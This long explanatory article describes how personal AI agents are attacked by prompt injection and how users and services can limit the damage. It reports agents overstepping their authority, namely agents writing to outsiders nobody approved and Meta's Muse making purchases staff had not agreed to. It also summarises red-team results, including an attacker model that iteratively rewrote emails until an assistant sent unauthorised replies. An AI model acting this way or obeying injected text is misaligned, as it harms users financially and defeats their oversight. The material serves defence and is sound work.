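Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested an email assistant whose user had not authorised it to send anything. A second model wrote emails designed to make the assistant reply anyway, and revised them after each failure. The second model succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The best emails also worked without further changes on GPT-5.4 (63.3%) and Gemini 3 Pro (92.6%).

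These rates are for a persistent attacker who had up to 45 attempts per scenario and knew the assistant's instructions. Those instructions told the assistant not to ask the user before sending, which ruled out the easiest way to check a false claim.

A further experiment had no attacker. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked the agent to do something it was allowed to do and also to write to an outsider, which nobody had approved. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the researchers added a statement that messages to outsiders needed the user's approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. This may be the paper's most useful result for users, because they can state such a limit in one sentence.

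#### The best reply

An injection that fools an agent does no harm if the agent can't act on it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a proof along these lines, checked with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. As soon as the agent reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool that an injection could misuse. Under the proof's assumptions, an injection can then cause only leaks that a reference agent, used for comparison, could also produce. This holds however the model responds to the text.

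The proof covers injections that each trigger a single tool call, on a schedule fixed in advance. It doesn't cover realistic attacks in which a model decides when to obey based on a secret, a tool's reply depends on the call, or the planning component is untrustworthy.

The two papers are compatible. An agent that gives up its tools avoids the attack but makes the other error, blocking some legitimate actions. If the woman with the broken boiler used such an agent, it would probably lose the ability to pay as soon as it opened the plumber's invoice. For payments and messages to strangers, that is often the less harmful mistake, so the reply is convincing where a user can accept the inconvenience.

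Actual products may fall short of the proof. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, tested two controls that restrict what an agent can do, using five models and 200 test cases for each. In nine of the ten comparisons, the results with and without the control were too close to tell apart. The benchmark used its own adaptations of both controls, so better versions might have more effect.

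### The newest scores

Developers report prompt-injection results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. Independent results are rarer. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that covers prompt injection among other risks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and says it controls the findings. The tracker has the widest range of results for current models. Attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

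*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 28 scenarios with 1,130 attacks, and Anthropic helped develop it with British and American government institutes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded across 129 scenarios in the system card's browser tests. VentureBeat reports separate coding tests for the earlier Opus 4.8.

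OpenAI's system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, published on 7 October 2026, has a section on prompt injection. In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% on defense against malicious instructions in outside content and 99.99% against direct ones.

| Model | Test | What the percentage measures | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
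| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | Compromised within 15 attacks | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | Compromised within 15 attacks | 94.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Benchmark in Anthropic's card | One attempt | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Benchmark in Anthropic's card | Within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Benchmark in Anthropic's card | Within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark in Anthropic's card | One attempt | 0.5% |
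| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, attacker adapts | One attempt, no added safeguards | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, attacker adapts | One attempt, with safeguards | 2.09% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of outside content | 100% minus the reported score | 2.87% |

The figures in the last column come from different tests, so they don't give a fair ranking of the models. Claude Opus 4.8 appears there with both 0.5% and 7.03% for a single attempt. The 7.03% comes from a test in which the agent was writing code and the attacker adapted to its responses. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) warns that tests with a fixed set of attacks give "a false sense of security", because a real attacker can design an attack around a particular defence. Added safeguards reduced the 7.03% to 2.09%, so a figure for a model alone may not describe the product that a customer uses.

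The percentages also measure different things. In Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and Anthropic reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded with its improved safeguards in place. One success in 100 attempts would add little to that average, even though the user of that environment would have lost her data.

Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of what agents encounter, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. They weren't a random sample, and attackers will look for cases the testers left out. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

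Old tests also become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes a model trained to attack other models, reports that the company's latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests. Anthropic replaced an earlier Gray Swan benchmark for much the same reason. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review published in September, concludes that studies with different agents, attacks and definitions of success show a partial reduction in risk but no general solution. The newest scores fit that conclusion, since the best models have become much harder to mislead but some models on sale remain easy targets.

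### How small rates accumulate

Suppose that an agent follows 0.1% of the hostile texts it reads, or one in 1,000. It resists a single text with probability 0.999. If the encounters are independent, it resists 1,000 of them with probability 0.999^1000, which is about 37%. The probability that it follows at least one is therefore

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

If an agent follows hostile texts at a rate *p*, the probability that it follows at least one of *n* such texts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a rate of 0.1%, this probability is about 10% after 100 texts and passes 50% at the 693rd. Keeping it below 5% over 1,000 texts would require the agent to follow no more than about one in 19,500.

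Real encounters are not independent. A strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. They were lower probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Once an attacker has succeeded in the easy ones, most of the remaining attempts are in situations where the agent resists the attack better.

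An agent that ignores a hostile email will probably ignore the same email tomorrow, so 1,000 copies of one email are much less dangerous to a user than 1,000 different emails. But if the email does work, it may work on many people's agents on the same day. With copies, the average is still one success per 1,000 encounters, but the successes are concentrated in a few attacks that each harm many people at once, while many users have no trouble.

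Dependence can also make things worse for an individual user. An attacker who sees how an agent responds can improve the next message, as the model that attacked Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email assistant did. A false memory from one successful email can affect many later tasks. The 63% is therefore best treated as an illustration of how quickly small rates add up, not a forecast for any particular mailbox.

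### Why the weakest agent matters most

When several agents read the same mailbox, a hostile email reaches all of them, and the attacker needs only one to obey. Suppose that a user has three agents, built on Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In Gray Swan's tests, attackers compromised these models 2.3%, 2.5% and 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks. If the three failed independently, the chance that at least one would fail is

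1 − (0.977 × 0.975 × 0.057) ≈ 94.6%.

Making the best of the three agents perfect would lower this only to 94.4%, while replacing the weakest with one at 2.5% would lower it to about 7%. The user should therefore start with her weakest agent, although she may not be able to tell from a product's advertising which model it runs on.

The weakest agent's access also matters. If it can only check the weather, obeying a stranger may do little harm unless it can pass text to an agent with more access. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) found that four of six connected agents obeyed at least one of 14 kinds of attack, despite instructions to reject unauthorised requests. Screening messages at each handover between agents cut the success rate of indirect injections from 43% to 9.5%.

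### What nobody has measured

No public source gives a rate of harm among ordinary users. Calculating one requires three numbers: how many hostile texts a typical user's agent reads in a year, how often the finished product follows the instructions in one, and how often that leads to a loss. Tests give a rough idea of the second number for some models. The Moltbook counts give some evidence about the first, but only for one unusual platform. The third appears to be unknown, and users may never notice some of their losses.

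The uncertainty is large enough to change a decision. If a user's agent reads 50 hostile emails a year and follows 0.2% of them, the formula gives about a 10% chance that at least one attack succeeds that year. At 2%, the chance is about 64%. Both rates fall within the range of current test results, and the 50 emails are a guess.

Meta says how many people have used Muse, but there is no count of the people it has harmed. Reid and colleagues note that researchers often don't agree on how to estimate the failure rate of even a single agent. A provider could make a better estimate because it can see its agents' actions and its customers' complaints, but it would also have to count losses that involve no attacker. Nobody tricked Muse into sending out Matt Robb's address, so even a perfect record of prompt injections would not have included his case.

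## Limiting what each agent can reach, spend and keep

A user can limit how much damage a personal agent could do by acting for the wrong party, although nobody can yet say how often that will happen. Limits work best when the service or the bank enforces them, because they then apply no matter what the agent has read. If the user only tells the agent about a limit, it works only if the model follows it. Muse, for example, apparently went below the minimum price that Matt Robb had set.

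The choices below apply to each agent and each account. An early choice can make a later one unnecessary. For example, an agent that can't pay for anything needs no spending cap.

### Whether to connect the account at all

The woman with the broken boiler could forward the plumber's invoice to her agent instead of giving it access to ten years of mail. Forwarding takes her a minute, so it is probably the better choice for a job that comes up twice a year. It doesn't work if she wants the agent to find invoices she has overlooked.

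Microsoft (2026) warns that a wrongly set permission may do more damage with an agent than with a conventional automated account, because an agent can work across several systems in one task. A firm should therefore decide separately whether to connect each system, rather than connect them all on the day it installs the agent.

An agent without access to an account can still receive that account's data by another route, such as a phone notification or a shared folder. The user may not notice until the agent mentions something from the account, as when Muse reminded a Meta employee about a Signal message.

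### Password or access token

A token is better than a password wherever a service offers one. If the service only has a login page, the user has to decide whether the job is worth giving the agent access to the whole account. A login from an unfamiliar place or an order nobody remembers can be a sign that a password has been misused.

Tokens can also grant more access than an agent needs. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested in late 2025 with the smallest set their advertised functions needed, and found six connectors that requested too much. ChatGPT's Gmail connector could only read mail, yet it requested permission for 50 operations, including changing and deleting mail, when 32 would have been enough. The companies may have corrected this since. A user can catch the problem before anything goes wrong by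 checking the consent screen for permissions the product shouldn't need, such as permission to delete when the product is advertised as read-only.

### Reading only or acting

Read-only access stops an agent from sending or deleting mail and from making payments. It suits jobs where the agent only needs to give advice, such as comparing train fares. It does little to protect privacy, since the agent may still pass on what it reads. For correspondence, a good compromise is for the agent to draft replies and the user to send them.

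Agents sometimes choose a more powerful tool than the task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six did so in over 30% of cases. The surest way to prevent this is to withhold the more powerful tool.

Users can usually find traces of an agent's unwanted actions in the sent folder, the bin or the order history. But unwanted reading leaves few traces, so users may first learn of a leak from a remark by somebody who shouldn't have known.

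### One task or standing access

Suppose the agent takes an hour to find the invoice, but its token stays valid for a year. It then has permission to read the mail for 8,760 hours, though it needed only one. *CreepScope* (2026), a paper on permission left over after use, distinguishes between authorising each action properly and keeping authority to a minimum over the whole life of a grant. Even when each action is properly authorised, an agent can still hold more authority than it needs.

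Standing access makes sense for recurring work, such as keeping up with a school calendar. Even then, the agent can begin with minimal scopes and ask for more when it needs them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that MCP's developers recommend this approach.

Standing access goes wrong when the user forgets what it covers, as Robb did with "always allow". A typical sign is an application on the mailbox's list whose purpose the user can't remember. Access for one task can be too narrow, so the agent stops halfway to ask for more, and a user tired of the interruptions may grant far more than it needs.

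### Fitting permissions to the task

Choosing the smallest sufficient permission by hand is tedious. Google Calendar alone has 17 scopes, and more than one of them will allow many of the same operations. Two research systems automate part of this work.

#### MiniScope

MiniScope sits between the agent and the user's services and starts with no permissions:

1. The agent submits its plan as a list of operations.
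2. MiniScope calculates the smallest set of scopes that covers the list.
3. If the user has not yet granted those scopes, MiniScope asks her. She can allow them once, for the session or always, or refuse.
4. MiniScope keeps her real credentials, gives the agent a temporary token, and checks every request against what she has granted.

The "smallest" set of scopes is the one that covers every operation in the plan with the lowest total, where MiniScope adds up the number of operations each scope permits. Suppose a plan involves finding a message and answering it. A "full mail" scope permits 50 operations, a "read" scope 20 and a "send" scope 3. "Read" and "send" total 23, so MiniScope requests those two, and the agent can't delete anything.

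Zhu and colleagues tested the system on the permissions of ten real applications, using requests written by language models. The system made the agent 1–6% slower. When they asked commercial language models to choose the permissions instead, the models found the smallest set only 70–83% of the time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

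If an injection causes the agent to try to delete mail, MiniScope has to request a new scope, which the user can refuse. MiniScope can't help with attacks inside a scope the user has already granted. Once the agent may send mail, an injection could change the recipient and MiniScope would let the message through. Counting operations is also a crude measure of danger, because one operation that reads private letters can matter more than ten that rename folders.

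The calculation also treats the agent's plan as fixed. Zhou and Zhang point out that a different plan might need less access. If one plan processes records locally and another sends them to an outside service, the second discloses more than the task requires, even with the smallest set of permissions it can run on.

#### Progent

The rules in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) can restrict the details of each action as well as which tool the agent uses. For the boiler, a rule could allow a payment only if it goes to the plumber and is no more than £200. Many agents lack such a check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common software for building agents, found that the software controls which tools an agent may use but, by default, does not authorise individual calls.

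A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. A separate program then compares the old and new rules mathematically. If the new rules allow nothing that the old ones didn't, they take effect at once. If they allow anything more, somebody has to approve the change, so a misled model can't widen the agent's permissions on its own.

Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks as without it. In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion of them on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of rule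 changes needed approval.

These are strong results, but both benchmarks use prepared attacks, and the main tests ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. The 0% result depends on the reviewer recognising a bad rule. Progent can't restrict an agent that works by clicking on a screen, which is how agents use many consumer sites. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge such systems by how many legitimate actions they block and how much effort they require from users, as well as by how many attacks they prevent.

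### A spending cap

In November 2026, an AI agent bought nine pizzas from Papa John's and paid directly from a customer's bank account. The purchase took place in a sandbox where the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, lets firms try out new products. TrueLayer, a payments company, and Lloyds Bank supplied the payment system. Tech.eu's *Papa John’s pizza order first UK cardless payment by AI agent* (2026) explains that the purchase used a variable recurring payment, in which a customer permits repeated payments of varying amounts from her account.

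The Paypers' *Papa John's, TrueLayer test AI-led Pay by Bank* describes the arrangement, called a mandate:

1. The customer authorises the mandate once in her banking app and chooses her own limits.
2. The agent requests a payment without ever receiving her banking password.
3. The bank checks the payment against her limits and declines it if it is too large.
4. She can cancel the mandate with the shop or in her banking app.

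TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card* reports that the mandate in the trial capped spending per transaction and per month. The transaction cap limits the loss from any single mistake, and the monthly cap limits the total. With caps of £30 per payment and £100 per month, a misled agent could still make three payments of £30 and one of £10. A low cap blocks more mistakes but also more of the purchases the user wants. A series of payments just under the cap is a warning sign, and so is a declined payment, because it means the agent tried to spend more than the user allowed.

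The trial shows that a bank can enforce a cap on an agent, but it was an easy test because the agent belonged to the shop rather than the customer, and the customer's group confirmed the order before payment. TrueLayer's *The three levels of agentic autonomy* describes payment by an agent with no person present as "Not yet" possible, because it needs such mandates and clearer regulation.

A cap of $250 enforced in this way would have stopped a payment like the $888 for the dog insurance that Muse bought.

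#### Caps add up

Suppose the woman has agents from three providers and lets each spend £100 a month. She can still lose £300 a month if every agent keeps to its limit. If the limits reset on the first of the month, the agents could spend £300 on the 31st and another £300 the next day. If each agent has a separate £100 mandate with each of four shops, the total rises to £1,200.

To hold the total at £100, the bank has to count all the agents' payments against one shared cap. The providers can't easily do this, since none of them sees what the others' agents have spent. The sandbox trial involved one agent and one shop, so it didn't test a shared cap.

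Even a shared cap can fail if two agents use it at the same moment. Suppose £100 remains, and one agent wants to spend £70 and another £60. If both check the balance before either pays, they can spend £130 in total. Zhou and Zhang describe the solution, in which the system checks the remaining amount and reserves the amount needed in a single step. Once the first agent has reserved £70, only £30 is left, so the second has to stop. If a payment times out, the £70 should stay reserved until the bank confirms whether it went through. A retry also needs the same identifier as the original attempt, so that the shop can recognise it and not charge twice.

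Until banks offer a shared spending cap for agents, a user can approximate one by keeping £100 in a separate account with no overdraft and giving all three agents access only to that account.

### Which actions need approval

Human approval can catch a mistake that no rule covers, but it takes time and works only if people can tell a bad request from a good one. Two experiments in 2026 measured how well people can do this.

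#### What people approve

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file and ask to send that file to the auditor. A short request looks harmless because the recipient and the tool are both permitted.

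Groups of 20 saw the requests on four different screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
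| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With the ordinary screen, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from showing them more information. The consequence statement may have helped further. After adjustment, its advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Hossain and colleagues used unpaid volunteers from social media and did not register their analysis in advance. Real users also see far fewer unsafe requests than the volunteers did, so they may look less carefully after approving 200 harmless ones in a row.

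#### Rules made in advance

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested standing rules as a possible way to reduce the number of requests. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action separately, another had a model review the actions, and the last set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

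The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action separately, and 14.5 points less than the model. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them anyway. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, about 60% of those it faced. People approved 133 of them, and the other 15 ran automatically. The 20-point difference implies that people who approved each action separately still let through about 40%.

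Fatigue alone doesn't explain this result, because the group with rules saw fewer requests, an average of 10.9 compared with 18. Perhaps people who had written rules felt protected by them, but Yan compared whole designs, so he can't isolate the cause. One simulated day is also too short to show how months of requests affect people's attention.

#### What approval adds

Approval works like a second filter. The user whose agent reads 50 hostile emails a year and follows 2% of them has a 64% chance of at least one successful attack in that time. If every harmful action needed her approval and she gave it 55% of the time, 1.1% of the emails would succeed, and the yearly chance would fall to about 42%. If she approved only 24.2%, the rate measured for the best screen, it would fall to about 22%. These are rough estimates, because they assume that her approvals are independent of each other and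 that she behaves like the volunteers. Approval reduces the risk, but the risk remains large if the agent itself is easily misled.

She should therefore save her attention for actions that are hard to undo or affect other people, such as paying someone new, writing to a stranger, permanently deleting something or expanding an agent's permissions. She can set actions she doesn't expect to need to "never". Each approval request should state the recipient, the amount or content, and where the content came from.

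A chat instruction to ask first does not replace a control in the harness. Yan adds that the user in one case, apparently Summer Yue, had told the agent to "confirm before acting". Approvals that fail as a check are also hard to find afterwards, because the log contains a valid yes from the user. A user who can't remember refusing a request in months may have stopped reading them.

### Muse's safeguards as an example

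Meta combines several of these limits in Muse. The descriptions below come from Meta or from reports of its launch announcements, and no independent test of the safeguards appears to have been published.

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A separate virtual machine (a software-isolated computer) for each user | One user's agent reaching another user's data | Misuse of the user's own connected accounts |
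| Sentinel, a separate component that checks actions and outgoing traffic | Actions and disclosures outside the user's permissions | Anything that a broad permission covers |
| Credentials hidden from the model | An agent revealing a password | Harmful actions after a proper login |
| A one-time card number for each approved purchase | Reuse of a stolen card number | A wrong purchase that the user approves |
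| Approval of every purchase | Purchases the user knows nothing about | Approval without reading |

Mathrubhumi reports that Sentinel stops Muse before Muse transfers money, completes a purchase or sends an email. The model works with placeholders for the user's credentials, and the real ones replace them only when a request leaves the machine. This resembles how MiniScope separates credentials.

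At launch, company policy rather than encryption kept Meta's staff out of a user's machine. Meta had announced a version with an encryption key that only the user would hold, but it did not ship with the product.

Meta also says that Muse ignores one-time codes and password-reset links in a connected mailbox. If this works, Muse can't be used to get from the mailbox into the user's other accounts. Another provider's agent with access to the same mailbox could still read the links.

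The purchase rule is the hardest to reconcile with other evidence. Meta says that every purchase needs approval, but its employees reported an insurance policy and a non-refundable booking that they had not agreed to. Both statements may be true, because staff use test versions. An outside test could have helped clarify this, but Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* reports that, according to the FCA's head of innovation, Meta declined a suggestion to test Muse in the sandbox. Meta says it has "engaged constructively" with regulators.

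With Muse, the user approves each purchase, which is charged to her card. Media Drum World points out that a card has no built-in ceiling for an agent. A one-time card number is less useful to a thief, but it caps the amount only if the issuer ties it to the approved price. With the pizza mandate, the bank refuses any payment above the limit, even if the customer, the shop and the agent have all made a mistake. Ideally, a user would have both approvals and a cap, since she might approve a large wrong purchase without reading the request, and a cap alone would still let small ones through.

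### When access ends

If an agent's access has an end date, the user doesn't have to remember to withdraw it. The end date can also stop a useful job without her noticing, so a reminder a few days before is worthwhile. If a service doesn't offer end dates, she can add a calendar reminder to withdraw access herself.

#### Withdrawing access

If an agent is misbehaving, she should begin with the service, because the service can refuse requests whatever the agent does:

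1. In the account's security settings, open the list of connected applications and remove the agent. This revokes its token.
2. If the agent used a password, change it and sign out all other sessions, since a browser that is already logged in may stay logged in.
3. Cancel any payment mandate in the banking app, and remove saved cards.
4. Disconnect the account in the agent's own settings and delete scheduled tasks.
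5. Repeat this for any other agent that received part of the work.
6. Check the sent folder, recent orders and pending payments.

She can test the result by asking the agent to read a harmless message from the account. If it produces a recent one, it can still reach the account somehow. If it produces only old ones, it may be using a stored copy.

#### Actions already under way

What she can still prevent depends on how far an action has gone, as Zhou and Zhang explain.

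| State of the action | What revoking access does | What else she has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has not sent the request | Blocks it | Delete the scheduled task |
| The service has accepted the request but not finished | Does not cancel it by itself | Ask the service to cancel |
| The request timed out | Blocks a retry, but the original may have gone through | Ask the service what happened |
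| The payment or message has arrived | Nothing | Ask the recipient for a refund or deletion |

If the agent's £180 payment to the plumber times out and the user then revokes the agent's access, the bank may still have completed the payment. She shouldn't pay him again straight away, and she should treat the £180 as spent until the bank tells her otherwise.

#### Data the agent has already copied

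After a user revokes an agent's token, copies of her mail may remain in the agent's memory, in its provider's records, in a calendar or folder, and with any other agent that read them. Each copy has to be deleted separately.

Meta says that Muse users can edit what it remembers, make it forget a person or topic, or reset it to delete all their Muse data. They can also opt out of letting Meta use their interactions to improve its AI, which is allowed by default. These controls apply only to Meta's copies, so resetting Muse would not delete a note that the user's Dot had made from a calendar both agents could read.

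A false memory planted by an email can also remain after the agent is disconnected from the mailbox. She should therefore read through what the agent remembers before giving it another task, or reset it if she can't tell which notes are true.

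## Proving an agent's permission to a service, and deciding whether to admit it

A bank can hold an agent to a £100 limit only if it knows that an agent is making the payment. If the agent logs in with its user's password, the bank treats it as the customer and applies her own, much higher limits. It therefore helps if an agent can prove what it is, who it works for and what she has allowed it to do. The service still has to decide whether to let the agent in, and in October 2026 several of the largest American banks decided not to.

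### Telling an agent from its user

Without such proof, a service has to guess whether a person or an agent is in control. Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, sells a tool for this. It analyses thousands of signals from the device, the network and the visitor's behaviour to identify agents and the providers they come from, according to The Paypers' *Plaid launches Agent Detection for AI agents*. Plaid says that in its own tests on live traffic, the tool found 2.3 times as many agent sessions as competing products, with no more false alarms. That comparison doesn't show how many agents went undetected. If a competing product found 20 of every 100 agents, for example, Plaid's tool would find 46 and miss 54.

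False alarms matter because most visitors are people. Suppose a bank has a million logins a day, 1,000 of them by agents. A tool that recognises 90% of agents and mistakes 0.1% of people for agents would flag 900 agents and 999 people, so more than half of those flagged would be ordinary customers. The figures are illustrative, but any detector has this problem while agents are rare.

Even with a perfect detector, the bank could recognise Muse and still not know whether the customer had asked it to pay that bill. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that a service should be able to verify three facts: that the visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. The paper's term for an arrangement that allows this is *authenticated delegation*.

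### Buying one plane ticket

Their design builds on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that lets people sign in to one site with an account from another. It uses three tokens:

- The *user ID token* comes from an identity provider, such as Google, and states who the user is.
- The *agent ID token* identifies the agent, and can also list its abilities and known limitations.
- The *delegation token* links the other two and sets out what the agent may do, until when, and where a service can check whether the user has withdrawn it.

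The delegation token is a grant that the user signs digitally. Her device computes the signature from the text of the grant and a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If somebody changes $400 in the grant to $4,000, the check fails.

South and colleagues mention buying a flight as a case where a service should enforce a spending limit. Suppose that a man wants to fly to his sister's wedding and has an agent that plans his travel:

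1. He signs in to his identity provider and registers the travel agent there.
2. He signs a grant that allows it to buy one ticket for up to $400 before 18:00 that day.
3. The travel agent asks another provider's booking agent to make the purchase. It signs a second grant, for one ticket up to $350 before 18:00, and attaches the man's.
4. The booking agent chooses a ticket and sends the airline its request with both grants.
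5. The airline checks the grants and either sells the ticket or refuses.

South and colleagues only outline how one agent should pass its limits to another. In their version, the second agent translates the limits into rules for its own system, and the user or the first agent approves the translation. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, want grants to narrow at each step along a chain, which security engineers call *attenuation*. The $350 grant follows this principle.

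#### What the airline checks

The airline needs to establish five things before it sells the ticket:

- The man's signature is valid, and his grant names the travel agent.
- The travel agent's signature is valid, and its grant names the booking agent.
- The program making the request holds the booking agent's secret key.
- The second grant allows nothing that the first does not.
- The request fits both grants, and nobody has used or withdrawn either of them.

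If *S*₁ is the set of purchases that the first grant allows and *S*₂ the set that the second allows, a purchase passes only if it belongs to both. With spending limits, the lowest one applies:

min($400, $350) = $350.

A longer chain works the same way, so a further agent can lower the limit or leave it alone but can't raise it.

| The request | The airline's answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A $380 ticket at 17:00 | Refuses | It exceeds $350, though the man would have allowed it |
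| A $340 ticket at 18:05 | Refuses | Both grants have expired |
| A second ticket, for $150 | Refuses | The airline has already sold one ticket under these grants |
| A $390 ticket for a third agent, to which the booking agent granted $390 | Refuses | The booking agent had only $350 to pass on |
| A $340 ticket for a stranger who copied the grants | Refuses | The stranger doesn't have the booking agent's key |
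| A $340 ticket for the day after the wedding | Sells | Neither grant mentions a date |

The airline can verify the man's grant, but it doesn't know about the wedding. If he had included the date and destination in the grant, the airline would have refused the last request. The booking agent could still have bought a ticket for a flight that landed an hour after the ceremony, or a ticket he couldn't change. Each condition prevents one kind of wrong ticket, but only if he thinks of it beforehand and the airline's software can check it.

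South and colleagues make a related distinction between limiting an agent's resources and limiting its tasks. Ordinary software can reliably keep an agent out of a folder or an account, because somebody can list them in advance. An open-ended task is much harder to turn into rules. They therefore recommend relying primarily on firm resource limits and adding instructions in ordinary language.

A prompt injection can exploit the same gap. If a hostile web page causes the booking agent to buy a ticket that earns somebody a commission, every signature the airline checks will still be valid.

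#### Approving the exact ticket

The man could instead approve one particular ticket. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how a payment system could enforce this. The paper comes from ChainIT, which has its own payment platform, so it is partly a case for a product.

Software computes a *digest*, a short fingerprint, from the payer, the payee, the amount and other details of the transaction. The person approves the transaction with that digest. If the agent later changes the payee or the amount, the digest changes and the payment system refuses the transaction. For the wedding, the details would have to include the flight's date.

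This stops an agent from substituting another ticket after the man has agreed, but he can still agree to the wrong one, and the experiments on approval requests suggest that people often do. He also has to be available when the agent finds a fare. Blackburn and colleagues therefore let an agent act alone within its grant and require approval of the exact transaction for anything beyond it, such as paying someone new or making an irreversible payment.

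#### Using a grant twice

A copy of a signed grant passes the same signature check as the original. In a *replay*, somebody presents the same valid grant again to make a second purchase. An airline can prevent replays at its own service by recording the grants it has accepted, but other airlines can't see that record. If the man's grant is valid everywhere, a booking agent that goes to three airlines at once can buy three tickets for up to $350 each, and he would owe up to $1,050 when he meant to buy only one ticket.

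He can avoid this by naming one airline in the grant. Otherwise, all purchases have to pass through one place that counts them, such as the bank that issued his card. In Blackburn and colleagues' design, the payment system issues a credential for one exact transaction, then uses up the credential when it makes the payment.

Withdrawal has a similar weakness. Suppose the man withdraws his grant at 16:30, but the airline last checked it at 16:00 and relies on the result for an hour. A purchase at 16:45 will still go through. Blackburn and colleagues let services rely on a recent check for low-risk transactions but require a fresh one for riskier transactions.

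#### What the proof depends on

Most people will not write a grant as formal rules. South and colleagues expect them to state their wishes in ordinary language, have a model translate these into rules, and review the result. The model may misunderstand, and the user may miss the error, especially in a long list of rules. A prompt injection at this stage could also make the grant too broad, and every later check would then confirm a permission the user never meant to give.

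The grant also has to be tied to a real person. South and colleagues suggest that an email account might be enough for some purposes, as it already is for many apps. A thief who takes over the account might then be able to sign grants as well.

Relying on an identity provider also reduces privacy, because the provider can see which services a person's agents visit and could build a profile from this. South and colleagues consider an alternative called *verifiable credentials*, signed statements that a user keeps herself and shows only in part. She could prove that she had authorised a purchase without disclosing everything else about herself. However, making expiry and withdrawal work on a large scale would take developers more effort.

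South and colleagues point to User-Managed Access, an existing extension of OAuth, as a way to set rules in one place and apply them to all of a person's agents. The woman with four agents could then change one rule instead of visiting four settings pages. Their design would also let her give an agent separate credentials for work and private life, so that a service would reject an attempt to use her employer's documents for a personal form.

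A service can also use an agent ID to check what an agent can't do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose text-only agent logs in to a medical portal under the doctor's credentials. The portal gives the agent a file that includes a video assessment. The agent can't process the video, so it writes a diagnosis without it. If an ID had listed this limitation, the portal could have sent the video to a person to watch.

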